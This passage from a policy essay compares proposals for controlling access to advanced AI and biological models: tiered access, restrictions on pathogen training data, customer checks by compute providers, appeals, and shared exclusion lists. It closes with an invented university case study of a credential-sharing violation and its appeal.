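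The license for a downloaded model at the two highest levels should forbid users from sharing it, but as with technical data, the developer may never find out if someone does.

The framework also can't restrict access to models that developers have already released. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an assessment of 57 leading biological tools, which found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Scientists have career reasons to keep releasing tools as open source. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, says that these committees reward open code and open weights. Few committees would give the same credit for a restricted release, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to host the model.

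Carter and Butchello want research funders to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. Funders are well placed to change incentives because scientists need their money before a model exists. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, is already planning a platform where access to data and tools depends on how easily someone could misuse them. Yassif wrote for NTI in early 2026 that the organization would next define its risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a demonstration platform.

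### Controlling the training data

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply controls earlier, to the data from which a biological model learns. They propose five levels:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | No restriction |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
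| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Verified identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use, with secure research environments |
| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance, with secure research environments and the strictest identity checks |

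The case for these controls is based on experiments with models such as Evo 2, which was trained on DNA sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of the training data, and it performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. After researchers trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting their sequences and at identifying coronavirus variants that escape immunity. Chan and colleagues describe the resulting ability as modest. The experiments suggest that excluding such data limits what a model can do, but that this achieves little if users can get the data elsewhere and train the model on it.

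Much sequence data is already public, so the proposed controls cover only new data. Bloomfield and colleagues expect laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to be especially important. They accept that the levels would need revising if models could learn the same things from sequences alone. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. Congress would fund a secure platform so small laboratories could comply, and user fees could help cover its running costs.

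### Three tiers under public control

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model is meant for all kinds of AI. Anyone could use "AI for Learning" anonymously, because its systems would have deliberately limited capabilities. "AI for Exploration" would serve researchers and businesses, with stricter registration and monitoring for more capable systems. Only vetted organizations could use "Full-Scale Frontier AI," and its developers would not publish the weights.

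Four factors determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. Each factor points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system is placed in the highest of these. A coding agent might score 2 for capability, 1 for its field and 2 for its declared use, but 3 for autonomy if it can work for long periods with authority over outside systems. It would then belong in tier 3. A good safety record can loosen the conditions within a tier but can't move the system to a lower one.

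Toh and Jain also give a mathematical version of the idea, in which the maximum breadth of access falls as capability, autonomy and potential consequences increase. They give no numbers for this maximum, so a regulator would still have to decide where each tier begins.

Assigning each system a single tier works badly for Anthropic's current models. Fable 5.2 is at the frontier of capability, so a strict reading of the rule would close it to the public, even though its safeguards block the most dangerous uses. A regulator could avoid this by treating each combination of model and safeguards as a separate system, but would then have to reassess the system whenever the company changed a classifier, which Anthropic did several times in 2026.

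Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes and an international standards body to define the tiers and govern access. They argue that companies that assign their own tiers lack independent verification, and that thresholds in legislation are slow and coarse. They acknowledge that restricting the best systems concentrates capability in fewer hands.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

An earlier proposal focused on the computing power needed to train large models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips. They wanted the government to require these companies to check the identity of customers who exceed a threshold of total computing operations, and to keep records and file reports on high-risk customers. Cloud companies already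 measure chip use for billing, so they could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's data.

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of infrastructure-as-a-service (cloud computing) providers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and President Biden's order on AI. Each provider would have needed a customer identification program and an annual certification. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*, a provider could also have faced penalties for failing to report a transaction that it knew, or should have known, might give a customer a large model suited to cyberattacks. The government could have inspected the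 identification programs when investigating foreign misuse, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule on chips has since addressed part of the problem.

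A cloud company can identify who trains a model, but it usually can't tell who will use the model afterward. The customer can also move the trained weights to another provider. Customer checks at the training stage could therefore support an AI company's access program but not replace it.

### Five questions for each design

| Design | Who qualifies | What proof | What limits onward transfer | Who supervises | Who pays for the system |
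|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know Your Scientist | Researchers whom a trusted institution vouches for | The institution's word and a check of exclusion lists | Hosted access | The institution and the AI company | The institution for vetting, the AI company for monitoring |
| NTI framework | Depends on the tool and the type of access | From an email check to project documents | Hosting and license terms | The developer or a shared platform | Developers, with help from funders |
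| Pathogen data levels | Researchers with an approved use, at the higher levels | Verified identity, then review of the use | Secure environments, watermarks and download limits | Local committees and a national board | Congress at first, then partly users |
| Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model | Depends on the system; vetted organizations for the top tier | Identity and purpose, with details left to public bodies | No public weights in the top tier | Public bodies, with logs of use | Not specified |
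| Checks on computing customers | Customers who pass identity checks and are not of concern to the government | Identity records | The provider can cut off computing power, but not a model the customer has taken away | The cloud company and the Commerce Department | Cloud companies, plus a new government team |

Carter and Butchello give the most practical account of what proof to require, because a developer could apply their checks now. Bloomfield and colleagues propose the strongest protection against onward transfer, because the most hazardous data never leaves the secure environment. It is also the most expensive, because training a large model there requires a lot of secure computing power.

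The designs offer much less to people who are harmed. Under Feldman and colleagues' Know Your Scientist, an institution that vouches for the wrong person risks its reputation and its access to models but does not have to compensate victims. Neither the data levels nor the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model includes a compensation scheme.

### Companies, governments and institutions as gatekeepers

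An AI company, like a firm selling private shares, can decide quickly and change its rules when the product changes. This speed matters when a new bypass makes existing safeguards inadequate. The company also sees how people use the model, which a government licensing office would not.

An AI company that vets customers also earns money from those it approves. It may be lenient with a large account or slow to admit a competitor. Anthropic sells a product that scans code for flaws and also reviews applications from security firms that may sell something similar. There is no public evidence that it has treated competitors unfairly, but an outsider would find it hard to tell. A firm that gets a stronger model six months before its rivals could win their customers, even if the AI company didn't mean to favor it.

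The government has no sales target and can check criminal records and intelligence, as it does in the select-agent program. It can also punish people who lie. But government review is hard to extend to large numbers of users and can be slow. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as a cautionary example. Its committees control access to human genetic data and can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or directed against research the agency dislikes.

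Some users may also distrust a government gatekeeper. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that scientists might withhold identifying information for fear of funding cuts or intimidation over their research. Foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, especially after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

A university or hospital knows its staff better than a company or government does. It can ask a supervisor whether a project exists, and it may notice when a researcher starts behaving strangely. But it also wants its scientists to have the best tools, and it may not act on what it knows. The Army institute where Bruce Ivins worked had warnings about him and let him continue.

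Vouching also requires someone to decide which institutions to trust. Feldman and colleagues leave this decision to each AI company. NTI's *Biosecurity Seal of Approval*, a set of draft standards for laboratories, shows what accreditation might require: a committee that reviews risky research, regular biosecurity training, and annual personnel screening that includes drug tests and psychological checks. Such standards would make it harder for a front company to pose as a research institute, but they would be excessive for a small group that uses AI only to study harmless proteins.

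The penalty for bad vouching can be too severe. Suppose a university has 400 approved researchers and one of them misuses a model. Cutting off all 400 would give the university a strong reason to vet people properly, but an equally strong reason to hide a problem it discovered. The AI company might also hesitate to do it. Suspending one laboratory, and increasing the penalty only if the university had ignored warnings, would be a more credible threat.

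Having institutions vouch for users suits biology better than cybersecurity. Turning a biological design into a real organism usually requires a laboratory, so few legitimate users would lack an institution. Many good software testers work alone, so requiring an employer to vouch for them would exclude people who find important flaws.

### Published criteria and appeals

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone can do after a bad decision. It does not object to tiers as such. Its sharpest criticism is of the US executive order on early access, under which the government uses a classified threshold to determine which models it sees first. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are defined in published law.

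RUSI also worries about each AI company negotiating with the government alone. Becoming a trusted partner can give a company a commercial advantage, and a company that has just fallen out with officials has little power to refuse their requests. An agreed standard would give the companies a common position to defend.

Anthropic now lists the evidence it wants from each type of applicant to its cyber program, so the criticism about criteria applies less there. The criticism about recourse still applies. A rejected applicant can submit a better application, but a customer who loses access mid-project needs an explanation and a quick review of the decision.

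Companies can reasonably keep some criteria secret, because an attacker who knows that 500 requests an hour trigger a review can send 499. But they can publish which documents they accept, the grounds for removal and how long decisions take without revealing how their detection systems work. Public standards can also cover sensitive access in some detail. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out six types of access for outside evaluators and rates each against a list of security risks. The project, which Google supported, covers evaluators rather than customers, but a similar table could help explain why one user gets more access than another.

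RUSI concedes that standards bodies may move too slowly. It suggests that companies and governments agree on minimum disclosure rules now and develop formal standards later. Companies could still change a classifier overnight, as long as they explained which users the change affected and how to challenge it.

Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to whoever adopts their design. Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed response time and an appeal to a neutral arbiter. Their approach is better, because a company that has accused a customer of misuse will find it hard to judge its own accusation fairly. Secret evidence complicates appeals, but an independent reviewer could see the full record and give the customer a summary.

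Appeals cost money, and a malicious user could use them to gain time. A company can limit that risk by keeping access suspended during the appeal if the possible harm is serious. For a minor breach of the rules, it could restore ordinary access while the reviewer decides.

### Sharing decisions between companies

If each company vets users separately, an honest laboratory has to prove the same facts several times, and a banned user can move to a competitor. Companies could reduce the repeated checks with a shared credential that confirms a person's identity and affiliation. To keep banned users from switching companies, Feldman and colleagues propose a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access because of misuse.

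The shared credential is easier to defend because the user asks for it and can see what it contains, and each company still decides whether to admit them. Its main danger is that a single mistake could let an impostor into several companies' models, so each company should still check whether the person needs the particular capability.

A shared exclusion list can do much more harm to an innocent person. Banks in Britain share reports of fraud through a nonprofit called Cifas, and an entry can leave someone without a bank account for years. The person can challenge it with the bank, with Cifas or through the financial ombudsman. An AI exclusion list would need similar ways to appeal. EU data-protection law would generally give people a right to know about an entry and have errors corrected. Companies would have to share only what the list needs, since a description of the suspicious requests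 could reveal a drug company's unpublished research.

US law gives banks some protection from liability when they follow set procedures to share information about suspected money laundering. AI companies that copied the practice would not automatically have the same protection. Egan and Heim saw a related problem for cloud companies and asked the government to publish guidance on how antitrust law applies to information sharing.

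Competitors who jointly refuse to serve someone may be conducting an illegal boycott under antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections to a Dallas securities dealer. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, largely because it had refused to tell him why and had given him no chance to respond. In 1985 the Court held that a lack of fair procedures does not by itself make an expulsion illegal, so a shared list would not automatically break the law. But Feldman and colleagues want a ban by the major companies to exclude an institution from almost the whole field, which is the kind of effect that would concern an antitrust court.

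Companies could reduce the risk by sharing facts and deciding separately. A company might record on the list that it removed a user on a certain date for selling access, and leave others to decide what to do. Similarly, NTI's draft standards suggest that if one organization refuses to publish a research paper because of the danger, another should consult the first before publishing it. An independent body could run the list, accept entries only on serious grounds and remove old entries. It should have no role in setting prices or deciding which customers each company serves.

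### A hypothetical application

In this invented example, a virology group at a US university wants to use a restricted biology model to help design influenza vaccines. The group consists of a lead scientist, five staff researchers and a visiting doctoral student from Brazil. A contractor from a software firm maintains its data systems. The AI company's program combines features of the designs above.

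The university has to register before anyone in the group can apply. It names a responsible official, shows that it has a biosafety committee and describes the project. The approval covers influenza vaccine design but not virology in general. These steps and the limit on the approval come from the select-agent rules.

Each applicant then shows a government ID on a video call, and the AI company checks the names against government exclusion lists, as an exporter would. The university confirms in writing that each person needs the model. The AI company relies on this letter much as a company selling private shares relies on one from an investor's lawyer or accountant, and the letter must likewise be no more than three months old.

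The student's home university is not registered, so the US university sponsors her. Her nationality doesn't disqualify her, but the US university's export-control office asks whether she could get controlled technology from the model. The group plans to publish its results, which the exclusion for fundamental research would normally cover. But the exclusion might not cover confidential technical information that the AI company supplies, so the office gets the company to confirm that the approved uses involve none. Her access will end on June 30, when she goes home.

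The contractor converts files and has no reason to ask the model about viruses. He fails the legitimate-need test, which also comes from the select-agent rules, and keeps using the public model. If his work changed, his employer could apply for access or the university could sponsor him.

The group therefore gets seven seats, each tied to one person's passkey. As an exporter would, the university writes a technology control plan that states where the group may store the model's answers and what happens when someone leaves. Everyone signs it. The AI company keeps a log of every request for 90 days, which serves the same purpose as a laboratory's inventory.

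One Friday night in March, the contractor is trying to repair a script before a deadline. The student sends him a temporary credential so he can test it. His test file, downloaded from a public database, includes proteins from several dangerous viruses. The script sends 3,000 requests in two hours, and the company's software holds back the answers because the requests don't fit the declared project. A reviewer freezes the student's seat and calls the responsible official.

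The official reports the cause the next day, as a laboratory must report a lost or released pathogen. Nobody intended any harm, but an unapproved person has used the model. The company suspends the student for a year, which covers the rest of her visit, but leaves the other six seats active. It also requires the university to retrain the group and stop staff from sharing credentials, requirements similar to a corrective action plan for a select-agent laboratory.

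She admits breaking the rule but appeals the penalty. People the FBI bars from working with select agents can also appeal, but her appeal goes to an outside reviewer, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. The reviewer has ten working days and can see the whole log, while she sees the company's reasons and the part of the log that concerns her seat. He finds that the test file was public, that the held-back answers never left the company's servers and that she told the truth immediately, and he cuts the suspension to four weeks.

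The company adds people to the exclusion list it shares with other AI companies only for deliberate misuse, and only after any appeal, so no other company receives her name. If it had shared every suspension immediately, she could have lost access to other companies' models that weekend, before anyone had looked at the test file.
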